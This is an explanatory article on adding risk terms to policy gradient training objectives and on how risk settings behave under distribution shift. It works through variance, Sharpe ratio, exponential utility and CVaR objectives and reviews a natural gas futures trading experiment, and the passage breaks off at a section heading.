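# Risk terms in policy gradient training: setting an AI agent's risk tolerance and keeping it stable when conditions change

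## Reward, risk and the ways a risk setting can be stable

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, called the agent, to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make actions followed by high scores more likely. Standard training aims for the highest average score and ignores how much individual scores vary. A developer who cares about this variation can add a risk term to the training objective. The term depends on the spread of outcomes or on the worst outcomes, not only on the average. A single number, the risk setting, controls how much weight the term has and therefore how bold or cautious the trained agent is.

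Researchers have tried the method in several fields, including trading, which is convenient because profit can serve as the reward and its variability is a familiar measure of risk. In *Deep Policy Gradient Methods in Commodity Markets*, Hanetho (2023) trained agents to trade natural gas futures (standard contracts to buy or sell gas at a set price on a later date) and concluded from tests on past prices that a risk term can adjust their risk tolerance. A developer who relies on such a term usually also expects its value to keep having a known effect when the agent meets conditions that were absent from training.

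### How a policy learns from reward

At each step, the agent receives an observation of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. Here it is a neural network whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. An episode is one complete run, such as a game or a trading period, and the return is the total reward the agent collects over it. In finance, "return" instead means the relative gain on a position, so a rise from 100 to 103 is a return of 3%.

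Many systems multiply a reward by a discount factor slightly below one for each step it is delayed. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a factor of 0.99 makes a reward of 1 worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Discounting makes an agent impatient but not cautious, because the agent still values a certain reward and an uncertain one equally if they have the same average and arrive at the same time.

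Policy gradient methods rely on policies that are partly random. For each observation the network assigns a probability to every available action, and the agent draws one. A change in the parameters changes these probabilities, and with them the chance of each possible run and the average return. The training algorithm needs the direction in which to move the parameters so that the average rises. As Murphy derives it, the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and this turns the unknown direction into an average over runs that the agent can actually carry out:

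∇J(θ) = E[ R · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters, J for the average return, R for the return of one run, and π(aₜ | sₜ) for the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ in situation sₜ. The environment's probabilities do not depend on θ and drop out of the formula, so the developer needs no model of the environment. The algorithm samples some runs, finds the parameter change that would make each action more probable, multiplies that change by the run's return, and takes a small step in the resulting direction. Williams published this procedure in 1992 as REINFORCE. A common refinement multiplies the change for each action only by the rewards that came after it, since earlier rewards contribute nothing on average. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes how the formula applies to language models, with the prompt as the situation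 and the whole answer as the action.

Suppose, for example, that an agent can take a sure 40 or an even chance of 100 or 0, and that its policy has one parameter and currently picks the gamble half the time. In the usual parametrisation, each trial's update is the reward times +½ if the agent gambled and times −½ if it took the sure amount, where plus means "gamble more often". A quarter of trials end in a won gamble and push the parameter up by 50, a quarter end in a lost gamble and leave it unchanged, and half end with the sure 40 and push it down by 20. The average push is 12.5 − 10 = 2.5 towards gambling, even though half of the trials push the other way. This estimate is unbiased as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) uses the term, meaning that it is correct on average over batches, although any one batch can miss the true gradient.

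### Why the standard objective is indifferent to risk

If the coin flip is replaced with a certain 50, half the trials push the parameter up by 25 and the other half push it down by 20, so the average is again 2.5. The variability of the coin flip therefore makes training noisier but doesn't change its average direction. With enough training, the policy will choose the coin flip almost every time, and it would do the same if the sure amount were 49.

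Variance is a frequent topic in papers on policy gradients, but it is usually the variance of the gradient estimate. To reduce it, practitioners subtract a baseline from the return, typically the agent's expected return in that situation. In the example the baseline is 45. Winning the gamble then pushes the parameter up by 27.5, losing it pushes the parameter down by 22.5, and taking the 40, which is below the baseline, pushes it up by 2.5. The average push is still 2.5, so the baseline makes learning steadier without changing the agent's indifference to risk.

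This indifference applies to reward, which need not equal money. If a developer sets the reward to the square root of the dollars won, the sure $40 gives a reward of 6.3 and the gamble gives 5 on average, so the agent learns to take the sure $40. A developer can therefore make an agent cautious by changing how reward depends on money, as well as by adding a separate term to the objective.

Many people would take the sure 40 too. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), by Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, cites evidence that most people in most circumstances show some risk aversion. This suggests that agents acting for them should be risk-averse as well, although the three researchers call this intuitive judgement uncertain. Rethink Priorities also points out that an agent with a reckless attitude to risk can expose its developers to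 legal, reputational and moral liability.

The certainty equivalent measures how risk-averse an agent is. It is the sure amount that the agent values exactly as much as a given gamble. For a risk-neutral agent, the coin flip has a certainty equivalent of 50, its average. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses the same choice to illustrate how it trains language models to be risk-averse, and aims for an agent that values the flip at about 38. Such an agent declines the gamble for a sure 39 and accepts it over a sure 37. It still takes clearly favorable bets, such as a 75% chance of 600 over a sure 5.

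### Spread, tail and ratio

Variance is the average squared distance of outcomes from their mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, gives this spread in the original units. The bad tail is the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst tenth, and a tail measure averages over that share alone. Counting a smaller share should make an agent more conservative, and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to the answers of language models. Gambles with the same variance can have very different bad tails, as shown by the three below, which have the same average and standard deviation. The last column uses the degree of risk aversion from Dhoot and colleagues, and all figures are rounded.

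| Choice | Average | Standard deviation | Average of worst tenth | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Even chance of 100 or 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 38 |
| 90% chance of 67, 10% chance of losing 100 | 50 | 50 | −100 | 31 |
| 90% chance of 33, 10% chance of 200 | 50 | 50 | 33 | 42 |

A variance penalty scores the three gambles equally. An objective based on the worst tenth of outcomes gives them very different scores and ranks the sure 40 above all three. By certainty equivalent, only the gamble with a small chance of 200 beats the sure 40. The developer's choice of measure therefore determines part of the agent's behaviour before anyone chooses a number for the risk setting.

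Finance often combines gain and spread in the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. Hanetho makes a high Sharpe ratio the goal of the trading agent. The ratio measures gain per unit of risk, but it doesn't measure how much risk the investor carries. For example, a trader who borrows at the risk-free rate to double a position doubles both the average excess return and the standard deviation, so the ratio doesn't change.

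### What can change after training

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent was trained on and those it meets in use. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as a change in the process that generates the agent's experience. Any of five parts of that process may change: the starting situation, how situations produce observations, how the policy runs on its hardware, how the environment responds to actions, and the reward. The change may happen between training and use or while the agent is operating. A scene can keep changing without a shift if the process stays the same, as when obstacles in a simulated grid advance one cell per step under a fixed rule. A shift occurs if the obstacles begin to move at random.

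In published benchmarks and their own grid experiments, Wibowo and colleagues found that the ranking of training methods depended on what changed, and that no method was best in every case. A claim that an agent is robust therefore needs to name the change tested. For risk attitudes, the most useful way to classify changes is by how they affect the outcomes and the way the agent encounters them.

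The same outcomes can start to occur at different frequencies. For example, the coin that paid 100 half the time now pays it 30% of the time, or a market has the same possible daily price moves as before, but the large ones happen more often. At 30%, the gamble averages 30, so even a risk-neutral agent should switch to the sure 40. A frozen policy, whose parameters no longer change after training, will keep taking the flip if nothing it observes reveals the new odds.

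The stakes can also grow. An agent with the risk aversion in the table values a coin flip for 100 at 38 and a coin flip for 1,000 at only 69, and no larger prize raises that figure noticeably. Its risk attitude is constant by construction, but the share of the average payoff that it would give up for certainty rises from about a quarter to over four fifths. A network trained only on small prizes has to extrapolate this curve correctly to larger ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained models on low-stakes gambles and tested them on astronomically large ones. The best methods raised the rate of safe choices on the large gambles from 2% to around 70%, which is substantial transfer but still leaves many unsafe choices.

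Some situations bring kinds of outcome that an agent never met in training. A trading agent trained only on gains and losses, for example, may be unable to sell its position because the market has closed. Dhoot and colleagues tested whether caution about money carries over to other goods. In Google's Gemma models, it carried over strongly to hours of computing time and more weakly to lives saved.

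Finally, the format of the decision can change while its odds and payoffs stay the same. Dhoot and colleagues moved the choice into a larger task, asked for it through a software tool, replaced numerical probabilities with words such as "likely", or removed the menu of options and let the model divide a budget freely. Without the menu, models trained directly on menu questions often answered in their old template and put the whole budget on the gamble. Format can also affect models that have had no such training. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik report in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) that conversational language models respond to the order of the options and to whether they are worded as gains or losses, while models trained for reasoning are largely insensitive to both.

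### Behaviour, exposure and preference

People who ask for a risk setting that stays stable under such changes may mean any of three things. Stable behaviour means the agent takes the same actions. For example, a trader that held a hundred contracts in a calm market still holds a hundred in a turbulent one. Stable exposure means the agent bears the same amount of risk, measured for instance by the standard deviation of daily profit or the average loss on its worst days. Stable preference means the agent keeps the same trade-off, demanding as much extra gain for an extra unit of risk as before.

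These aims can conflict. When prices swing more widely, the same position carries more risk, so an agent has to cut its position to keep its risk constant. An agent that keeps its trade-off between risk and reward constant may hold its position, cut it by that much, or do something in between, depending on how the turbulence affects expected gains. A risk manager with a loss limit needs stable exposure, whereas someone who delegates decisions to the agent would more naturally want it to keep the trade-off they chose.

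A change in how people perceive risk can easily look like a change in their attitude to it. In *Perceived Risk Attitudes*, Weber and Milliman (1997) asked commuters to choose between trains with uncertain arrival times. The commuters chose differently when the options meant losing time than when they meant gaining it, which looks like a change in attitude to risk. But their judgement of which train was riskier had also changed, and most of them kept the same preference for or against what they perceived as risk. A second experiment, with stock selections during winning and losing series, showed the same pattern. Weber and Milliman could separate perception from preference because they asked their subjects how risky each option seemed. A developer can't ask a trading network that question, and the network's parameters aren't separated into estimates of the odds and a trade-off between gain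 and risk. The developer has to infer the trade-off from the network's choices in situations where the observations make the odds plain.

Schildberg-Hörisch (2018), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, surveys the evidence on human risk preferences and finds them persistent but only moderately stable, and less stable than standard economic theory assumes. She notes that psychologists use a weaker definition of a stable trait, under which people largely keep their rank relative to one another, though each person's level may change. By analogy, a risk setting for trained agents would be stable if a stricter setting still produced a more cautious agent than a looser one, wherever the two agents operate. That would be useful to know, but a risk manager could not use it to set a loss limit.

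In the basic method, the risk setting is part of the training objective but not of the finished policy, so after training it affects the agent only through the parameters it helped to shape. Under the training conditions, a developer can measure its effect by changing the setting, retraining and comparing the agents. Under other conditions, it is an open question which of three things, if any, the setting still controls: the agent's actions, the amount of risk it takes, or the rate at which it trades reward against risk.

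## How risk is written into a policy gradient objective

The meaning of a risk setting depends on the objective it belongs to. A value of 0.01 could be the penalty per unit of variance, the curvature of a utility function or the share of outcomes that count as bad, and the trained agents would behave very differently in each case. The main objectives penalise the variance of the total return, penalise the variance of individual rewards, maximise a Sharpe ratio, apply an exponential utility function, or average only the worst outcomes.

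In the formulas below, R is again the return of one run, J is its average, and g stands for Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ). The standard gradient is ∇J = E[R · g].

### Variance of the total return

The most direct risk term subtracts a multiple of the variance V from the average return:

J − λV, where V = E[(R − J)²]

The coefficient λ is the amount of average return worth giving up to lower the variance by one unit. If rewards are in dollars, variance is in squared dollars, so λ is measured per dollar. At λ = 0.004, an even chance of $100 or $0 scores 50 − 0.004 × 2,500 = 40, so the agent is indifferent between the gamble and a certain $40.

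Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, derived the gradient of the variance for runs that come to an end:

∇V = E[R² · g] − 2J · ∇J

Sampled runs can be used to estimate E[R² · g] in the usual way, with the squared return in place of the return. J · ∇J is harder to estimate because it is the product of two averages. A single run cannot give an unbiased estimate of it, much as a single observation is not enough to estimate a variance.

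The one-parameter policy from the previous section, which gambles half the time, shows how large the error can be. Its average return J is 45, ∇J is 2.5, and R² · g averages 850, so the true gradient of the variance is 850 − 2 × 45 × 2.5 = 625. If the algorithm uses each trial's own return as its estimate of J, its estimate of J · ∇J averages 850 instead of 112.5, and the estimated gradient averages 850 − 2 × 850 = −850. Because the sign is wrong, a penalty built on this estimate would teach the agent to gamble more.

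One solution is to run two independent trials and multiply the return from one by R · g from the other, which gives a product that is correct on average. A running estimate avoids the second trial. Tamar and colleagues keep moving averages of the return and its variance, updating them quickly while changing the policy slowly enough for the averages to stay nearly current. They prove that this procedure converges to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change improves.

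The best policy overall may be a different one. Finding it is NP-hard in general, even with exact knowledge of how the environment works, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Part of the difficulty is that a policy's own randomness adds variance. At λ = 0.004, an agent that always gambles and an agent that always takes the sure amount both score 40, but an agent that gambles half the time scores 39.9. Training therefore pushes the policy towards whichever action it already takes more often. In this example, the starting policy determines what the agent learns for any λ between about 0.0038 and 0.0042.

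A developer can also set a limit on the variance and penalise only the excess. Tamar and colleagues train their agents this way. The limit is easier to interpret than λ, since its square root is a standard deviation in dollars.

### Variance of single rewards

Two traders can end the year with the same profit although one of them had far worse days. For a bank that checks its positions daily, this difference matters. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, therefore measure risk at each step. Their reward volatility is the variance of single rewards around the average reward per step, and their objective subtracts a multiple of it:

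m − λν², where ν² = E[(r − m)²]

Here r is the reward at one step and m is its average over the steps the agent passes through, with later steps discounted. The unit of λ is again "per dollar".

The gradient is the ordinary policy gradient with every reward r replaced by r − λ(r − m)². The average reward m also changes with the policy, but this adds nothing to the gradient because deviations from an average sum to zero. An unbiased estimate needs three sets of runs, two for independent estimates of m and one for the rewards. In practice, Bisi and colleagues use a single set and accept a small bias, which disappears as the number of runs grows. Standard algorithms need little change because the modified rewards add up over time like ordinary ones. Bisi and colleagues adapted TRPO, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy.

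A per-step measure ignores how rewards are related over time. Suppose an agent gains or loses $10 every day for 100 days, so that the daily variance is 100. If the days are independent, the standard deviation of the total is $100. If one coin toss decides all 100 days, the standard deviation is $1,000. If every gain is followed by an equal loss, the total doesn't vary at all. The reward volatility is the same in all three cases.

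Bisi and colleagues prove that the variance of the total return cannot exceed ν²/(1 − γ)², where ν² is the reward volatility and γ is the discount factor. Lowering the reward volatility therefore also limits the variance of the total. Limiting the variance of the total does not limit reward volatility, however, and they show this with two routes that have no randomness and the same total of zero. Rewards swing ten times as widely on one route as on the other. If the rougher route had even a slightly higher total, a penalty on the variance of the total would select it for any value of λ. A penalty on reward volatility can select the calmer route if λ is large enough.

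A coefficient tuned for one of these objectives may be badly wrong for the other. In the $10 example, the same λ gives the same trade-off under both objectives when the days are independent, but when one toss decides everything, λ must be a hundred times larger in the per-step objective to match the penalty on the total.

### The Sharpe ratio as an objective

Moody and Saffell, in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, trained agents on the Sharpe ratio itself. The ratio describes a whole period, while their agent learns after every trade, so they needed a measure of how much the latest trade changes the ratio. They keep a moving average A of the trading returns and a moving average B of the squared returns. The differential Sharpe ratio for a new return r is then:

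D = [B(r − A) − ½A(r² − B)] / (B − A²)^(3/2)

Their algorithm computes the gradient with the chain rule and doesn't rely on a random policy. It can do this because the trading return is a known function of the current position, the previous position and the cost of moving between them, and the positions depend on the network's parameters. In simulated trading between US stocks and Treasury bills from 1970 to 1994, with retraining every year, a group of these agents deciding by majority vote reached a Sharpe ratio of 0.83, compared with 0.34 for buying and holding the stocks.

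This objective has no risk setting. The only adjustable number in it is the rate at which the moving averages forget old returns. It does imply a coefficient, however, which becomes visible in the gradient that Tamar and colleagues give for the ratio of average return to standard deviation:

∇(J/√V) = (1/√V) · [∇J − (J/2V) · ∇V]

The ratio's gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of an objective with a variance penalty of λ = J/(2V). The coefficient therefore depends on the agent's own results, and it rises without limit as the variance approaches zero. A sure 40 has no variance, so its ratio is infinite and higher than that of any gamble. Something similar may explain a result that puzzled Tamar and colleagues. In their simulated portfolio, the agent could buy an asset that might default and couldn't be sold early. The agent trained on the ratio almost never bought it, and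 Tamar and colleagues suggested that other risk measures might be more prudent.

Because of the squared return in D, the Sharpe ratio also penalises returns above B/A, as *The Recurrent Reinforcement Learning Crypto Agent* (2022) points out. For a strategy that earns 0.1% a day with a standard deviation of 1%, B/A is about 10%. A one-day gain of 15% improves the measured ratio less than a gain of 10%, and a gain of more than about 20% lowers it.

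The differential Sharpe ratio is still in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026) uses it as the reward for an agent that divides money among assets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025) compares it with a version that divides by downside deviation, a measure of spread that counts only negative returns. In that version, a larger gain always gives a larger reward.

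### Exponential utility

With exponential utility, the agent values a return R at −e^(−aR), so each further dollar adds less than the one before. The objective is the certainty equivalent of the return, also called the entropic risk measure:

C = −(1/a) · log E[e^(−aR)]

The coefficient of absolute risk aversion, a, has the unit "per dollar", like λ. For small gambles, *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) gives the approximation C ≈ J − (a/2)V in this notation, so a should be about twice λ. In the example, the agent is indifferent at a ≈ 0.0082, close to twice 0.004. An agent that values the same coin flip at 38, as in the previous section, has a = 0.01. Many papers write β for −a, so a negative β means the agent is cautious and a positive β means it is bold.

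Exponential utility gives constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), which means that an agent's existing wealth doesn't affect its choices. Adding wealth w multiplies every term e^(−aR) by the same factor e^(−aw), which raises the certainty equivalent of every option by w and leaves the ranking of the options unchanged.

The gradient reweights the sampled runs:

∇C = −(1/a) · E[ (e^(−aR) / E[e^(−aR)]) · g ]

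The algorithm gives each run a weight that falls exponentially with its return, and training makes heavily weighted runs less likely. For the policy that gambles half the time, with a = 0.0082, a lost gamble has a weight of 1.39, the sure 40 has 1.00 and a won gamble has 0.61. After the algorithm subtracts a baseline, a win pushes the parameter up by about 24, a loss pushes it down by about 24, and the sure amount doesn't change it. The pushes cancel because the agent is indifferent between the gamble and the sure 40. Under the risk-neutral objective, a win pushed the parameter up by 27.5 and a loss pushed it down by only 22.5.

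These weights depend on the size of the returns and can become extreme. If the prize is 1,000 instead of 100, a lost gamble gets about 3,700 times the weight of a won one. Over long runs, the exponentials can become too large for a computer to represent, or so small that they round to zero. To address this, Granados and Pacheco store logarithms of the exponential values and rescale and clip the updates. On a standard pole-balancing task, their version found the best policy at all four risk settings, while learning the exponential values directly found it at one. They also derive a gradient that uses estimates of future value at each step instead of weighting whole runs.

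Without discounting, an algorithm can find the certainty equivalent of a whole run under exponential utility by working backwards, replacing what lies ahead at each step with its certainty equivalent and using the same risk setting a throughout. This method fails with discounting. Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, explain that the effective setting shrinks by the discount factor γ at every step, from a to γa and then γ²a. Later rewards count for less in the total, and an agent with exponential utility is less cautious about smaller stakes. With a discount factor of 0.99, the effective setting halves after 69 steps. The best policy can therefore choose differently in the same situation at different times.

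Porteus proposed an alternative in 1975 that keeps the risk parameter fixed at every step. Thoppe and colleagues built learning algorithms for it and gave an example in which an agent can get a reward of 1 per step, with a 1% risk of falling into a state where the reward is −10 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, a risk-neutral agent takes the risk because doing so has a value of 0.92, compared with 0.83 for waiting a step. Under Porteus's rule, with a risk parameter of 0.1, the risky action has a value of −47.6 and the safe one has a value of 0.

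The fixed-setting rule never values a policy above its certainty equivalent over the whole discounted run, so it errs toward caution, but the policy it selects may not be the best one for the whole run. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of rule in *Beyond Expectation* and show that the gap between the two valuations shrinks at least in proportion to the risk setting as the setting approaches zero. For strongly cautious agents, a developer has to decide which valuation the setting refers to.

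### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return within the worst fraction q of runs:

CVaR = E[R | R ≤ v], where v is the return that a fraction q of runs do not exceed

The tail fraction q has no unit. At q = 1 the objective is the ordinary average. No value of q makes the agent risk-seeking, whereas a negative λ or a negative a would. For the coin flip, any q up to one half gives a CVaR of 0, because the worst half of outcomes are all losses. At q ≈ 0.83, three fifths of the outcomes counted are losses and two fifths are wins, so the CVaR is 40 and the agent is indifferent.

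Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the gradient:

∇CVaR = E[(R − v) · g | R ≤ v]

The algorithm samples a batch of runs, sorts them by return, keeps the worst fraction q and sets v to the best return among those kept. It then averages (R − v) · g over the kept runs. In the standard policy gradient the baseline can be any constant, but here it has to be v, because changing the policy also changes which runs belong to the tail. Tamar and colleagues show that leaving v out can make the error arbitrarily large. Even with v, the estimate is biased, though the bias shrinks with the square root of the batch size. Small tail fractions need large batches, because at q = 0.05 the average uses only five of every 100 runs.

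Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, aim to reduce this waste. An algorithm that discards its best runs learns nothing from them, and sometimes it learns nothing at all. Suppose q = 0.1 and the policy gambles half the time. A quarter of all trials end with 0, so the worst tenth are all zeros, v is also 0, and every update is zero. The agent gets no push towards the sure 40, even though choosing it would remove those zeros.

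Luo and Delage use the fact that CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below q. A quantile is the return that a given share of runs do not exceed, and an algorithm can learn quantiles step by step from every run. Their objective mixes the usual CVaR gradient with a gradient for these quantiles. In test tasks where a risk-averse policy is easy to recognise, training with the mixture took far fewer runs than training with the usual gradient alone.

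Return capping, a 2025 method by Mead and colleagues, replaces the return R with the smaller of R and the threshold v. At each step, the agent receives the change in this capped running total, so every run contributes to learning. As the cap shows, CVaR counts each dollar in full up to the threshold and gives no weight to dollars above it, so the agent is risk-neutral among outcomes that all lie below the threshold. The agent's best action can depend on how much it has already earned, but many practical systems, including Luo and Delage's, use policies that respond only to the current situation because these are simpler to learn.

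CVaR depends heavily on whether risk is counted per decision or over the whole run. Suppose an agent must choose between a sure 4,000 and a hundred independent coin flips that each pay 100 or nothing. If CVaR with q ≈ 0.83 is applied to each flip separately, the agent is indifferent. If it is applied to the total with the same q, the flips are worth about 4,850, since wins and losses largely offset each other, and the agent takes them. The variance penalty and exponential utility give the hundred flips a value of 4,000 either way, because for independent gambles the value of the total is the sum of the separate values.

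### The same settings at ten times the stakes

Exponential utility weights a run by the size of its return, and CVaR weights it by its rank among other runs. *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues) combines the two in a gradient formula that multiplies the utility of each run's return by a weight based on the run's rank in the batch. A developer can choose each factor freely. Training on simulated robots took 13% longer than with a standard algorithm, partly because the method has to sort whole runs.

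The difference between size and rank matters when the stakes change. Multiplying every payoff by ten makes returns ten times larger but leaves their ranks unchanged. Three agents are all indifferent between the original coin flip and a sure 40. The table shows how each values the larger flip, where the sure alternative is 400.

| Objective | Setting | Value of an even chance of 100 or 0 | Value of an even chance of 1,000 or 0 |
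|---|---|---|---|
| Variance penalty | λ = 0.004 per dollar | 40 | −500 |
| Exponential utility | a = 0.0082 per dollar | 40 | 84 |
| CVaR | q = 0.83 | 40 | 400 |

The CVaR agent is still indifferent. It values an even chance of any prize at 40% of the prize, whatever the amount.

The exponential agent values the larger gamble at about 84, so it chooses 400 instead. As with the agent in the previous section, larger prizes barely raise this value, because it cannot exceed (log 2)/a, which is also about 84 here. The agent still always prefers the gamble to nothing.

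An agent that scores a gamble as its average payoff minus 0.004 times its variance can reject a gamble that cannot lose. If a fair coin flip pays either a prize or nothing, raising the prize from 100 to 1,000 increases the average tenfold, from 50 to 500, and the variance a hundredfold, from 2,500 to 250,000. The score is then 500 − 0.004 × 250,000 = −500, so the agent prefers nothing to the flip. The score peaks at 62.5 for a prize of 250, then falls as the prize grows, and is negative for any prize above 500. No sensible investor would turn down a free chance to win because the prize was too large, so a variance penalty can represent a reasonable attitude to risk only over a limited range of stakes.

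A developer would have to divide λ and a by ten to make the variance and exponential agents indifferent again. The same correction is needed if someone restates the rewards in a currency worth a tenth as much, or if the training software rescales them. A developer can avoid part of the problem by defining reward as a percentage gain or its logarithm, as Tamar and colleagues did in their 2012 portfolio simulation. The size of the account then no longer matters, but the size of the market's percentage moves still does. If those moves double, the variance quadruples, and a fixed λ or a has the same effect as if the stakes had doubled.

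## The natural gas futures experiment

In theory, a larger variance coefficient λ makes an agent more cautious. In a 2023 master's thesis at the University of Oslo, Hanetho tested this by training trading agents on European natural gas futures with four values of λ. The thesis also aimed to see how trading algorithms perform in extreme conditions, where critics expect them to fail. Its test period included the energy crisis of 2021 and 2022, when gas prices were unusually volatile.

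*Commodities Trading through Deep Policy Gradient Methods* (Hanetho, 2023), a condensed version of the thesis, reports the same experiment and also concludes that the risk term can adjust the agents' risk tolerance. In *Risk-averse policies for natural gas futures trading using distributional reinforcement learning*, Hêche, Barakat and colleagues (2025) later reached a similar conclusion for agents trained on CVaR, but only for two of the three algorithms they tried.

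### The agent's task and its reward

The agents traded the front-month contract, the one closest to delivery and usually the most heavily traded, at the Dutch TTF hub. The data run from 2011 to 2022. Hanetho took a new observation whenever a set value of contracts had been traded, rather than at fixed times. The threshold was a fifth of the average daily turnover over the past 90 days, so a normal day gave about five observations and a busier day gave more. The data set has just over 20,000 observations, or about 1,700 a year.

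At each observation the agent chooses a position between −1 and 1. At 1 it bets all its capital on a rising price, at −1 it bets all of it on a falling price (a short position), and at 0 it holds nothing. The agent sees the closing, highest and lowest prices of the last 20 observations and its own previous position. It has no information about weather, gas storage or news.

The reward for each step is:

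r = n − λ · V₆₀, where n = a · log(p′/p) − c · |trade|

Here a is the position, p and p′ are the prices at the start and end of the step, and c is a trading cost of 0.02% of the amount traded. The logarithm of the price ratio is close to the percentage change when the change is small. V₆₀ is the variance of the last 60 values of n, which cover about two weeks. An agent that holds a position of 0.5 while the price rises from 100 to 102 earns 0.0099 before costs. If its recent net returns had a standard deviation of 2% and λ is 0.1, the variance penalty subtracts 0.00004 from this.

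Hanetho wanted a high Sharpe ratio but trained the agents with a volatility penalty rather than on the ratio itself, citing earlier work suggesting that the penalty leads to a higher ratio. The variance term comes from *Cost-Sensitive Portfolio Selection via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), in which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained agents to divide money among cryptocurrencies.

### Two algorithms and two networks

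The actor-only algorithm is a version of REINFORCE. A network proposes a position, and during training the agent draws its actual position from a normal distribution centered on that proposal. The standard deviation starts at 1 and shrinks by 10% after each pass through the data until it reaches 0.01. The algorithm updates the network after every 128 observations.

The actor-critic algorithm trains an actor network, which chooses the position, and a critic network, which learns to predict the reward from the situation and the position. Training adjusts the actor towards positions for which the critic predicts a higher reward. Both networks learn from random samples of the latest 1,000 observations, or about seven months of trading.

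Both algorithms optimize only the next reward. Hanetho assumed that the agent's trades don't affect market prices, so the value of an action is the reward that follows it, and the discount factor can be zero.

The thesis pairs each algorithm with two types of network. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters along the price series to detect short patterns, while a long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the series in order and retains information from earlier steps. The four resulting agents are called PG-CNN, PG-LSTM, AC-CNN and AC-LSTM, where PG stands for the actor-only policy gradient and AC for actor-critic.

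The agents trained on natural gas futures prices from 2011 to 2013. Hanetho used prices from 2014 to 2016 as a validation set to decide when to stop training. The test covered 2017 to 2022, and the agents kept learning during it. Because training involves chance, Hanetho ran the agents ten times and averaged the results.

### How risk and profit changed with λ

The table gives averages over the four agents, with returns and standard deviations per year. Maximum drawdown is the largest loss from a previous peak. Buy-and-hold means keeping a position of 1 throughout.

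| Strategy | Standard deviation | Return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | 0.721 | 0.271 | 0.376 | 0.877 |
| λ = 0 | 0.591 | 0.307 | 0.533 | 0.710 |
| λ = 0.01 | 0.383 | 0.314 | 0.820 | 0.562 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.262 | 0.202 | 0.723 | 0.404 |
| λ = 0.2 | 0.243 | 0.168 | 0.681 | 0.394 |

On average, standard deviation and maximum drawdown fell as λ rose, with most of the change at small values of λ. Raising λ from 0 to 0.01, a twentieth of the tested range, accounted for 60% of the total fall in standard deviation. By λ = 0.1, 95% of the fall had occurred, and doubling λ to 0.2 made little further difference.

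The first increase in λ also reduced the standard deviation by about a third, while the average return stayed about the same. An agent with λ = 0 is trained only to maximise return, so in principle a penalty can't raise its return in training. In the test, however, two of the four agents earned more with λ = 0.01 than without a penalty, which suggests that the unpenalised agents took some risks that had paid off only in the training data. A trade-off between profit and risk appeared only at the larger values of λ.

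The averages hide a difference between the two algorithms, which becomes visible in the standard deviations of the individual agents:

| Agent | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG-CNN | 0.558 | 0.437 | 0.356 | 0.298 |
| PG-LSTM | 0.502 | 0.326 | 0.264 | 0.247 |
| AC-CNN | 0.610 | 0.471 | 0.239 | 0.198 |
| AC-LSTM | 0.694 | 0.300 | 0.190 | 0.229 |

For both actor-only agents, risk falls with each increase in λ. For AC-LSTM, it rises from 0.190 to 0.229 when λ goes from 0.1 to 0.2, so a developer who doubled λ to make this agent more cautious would have made it riskier. AC-CNN's standard deviation continues to fall over the same step, but its maximum drawdown, which a variance penalty doesn't directly limit, rises from 0.392 to 0.454.

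The actor-only agents also had higher Sharpe ratios, averaging 0.81 across all settings, compared with 0.57 for the actor-critic agents. The actor-only agents' ratio rose with λ up to 0.1 and then fell, while the actor-critic agents' ratio followed no regular pattern. Hanetho suggests that the critic causes the weaker results. If it predicts rewards inaccurately, the actor learns from wrong estimates, whereas the actor-only algorithm learns directly from the rewards.

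These results are firmer for risk than for the Sharpe ratio, because the test's roughly 10,000 observations allow a much more precise estimate of standard deviation. According to Hanetho, the ten runs differed little, but all ten traded the same six years of prices, so their agreement shows only that chance in training mattered little. Over six years, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 0.4 even if returns are independent. The differences of 0.04 to 0.14 between the three positive values of λ could easily be luck, so the experiment cannot establish which value is best.

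### Whether the most cautious agents stopped trading

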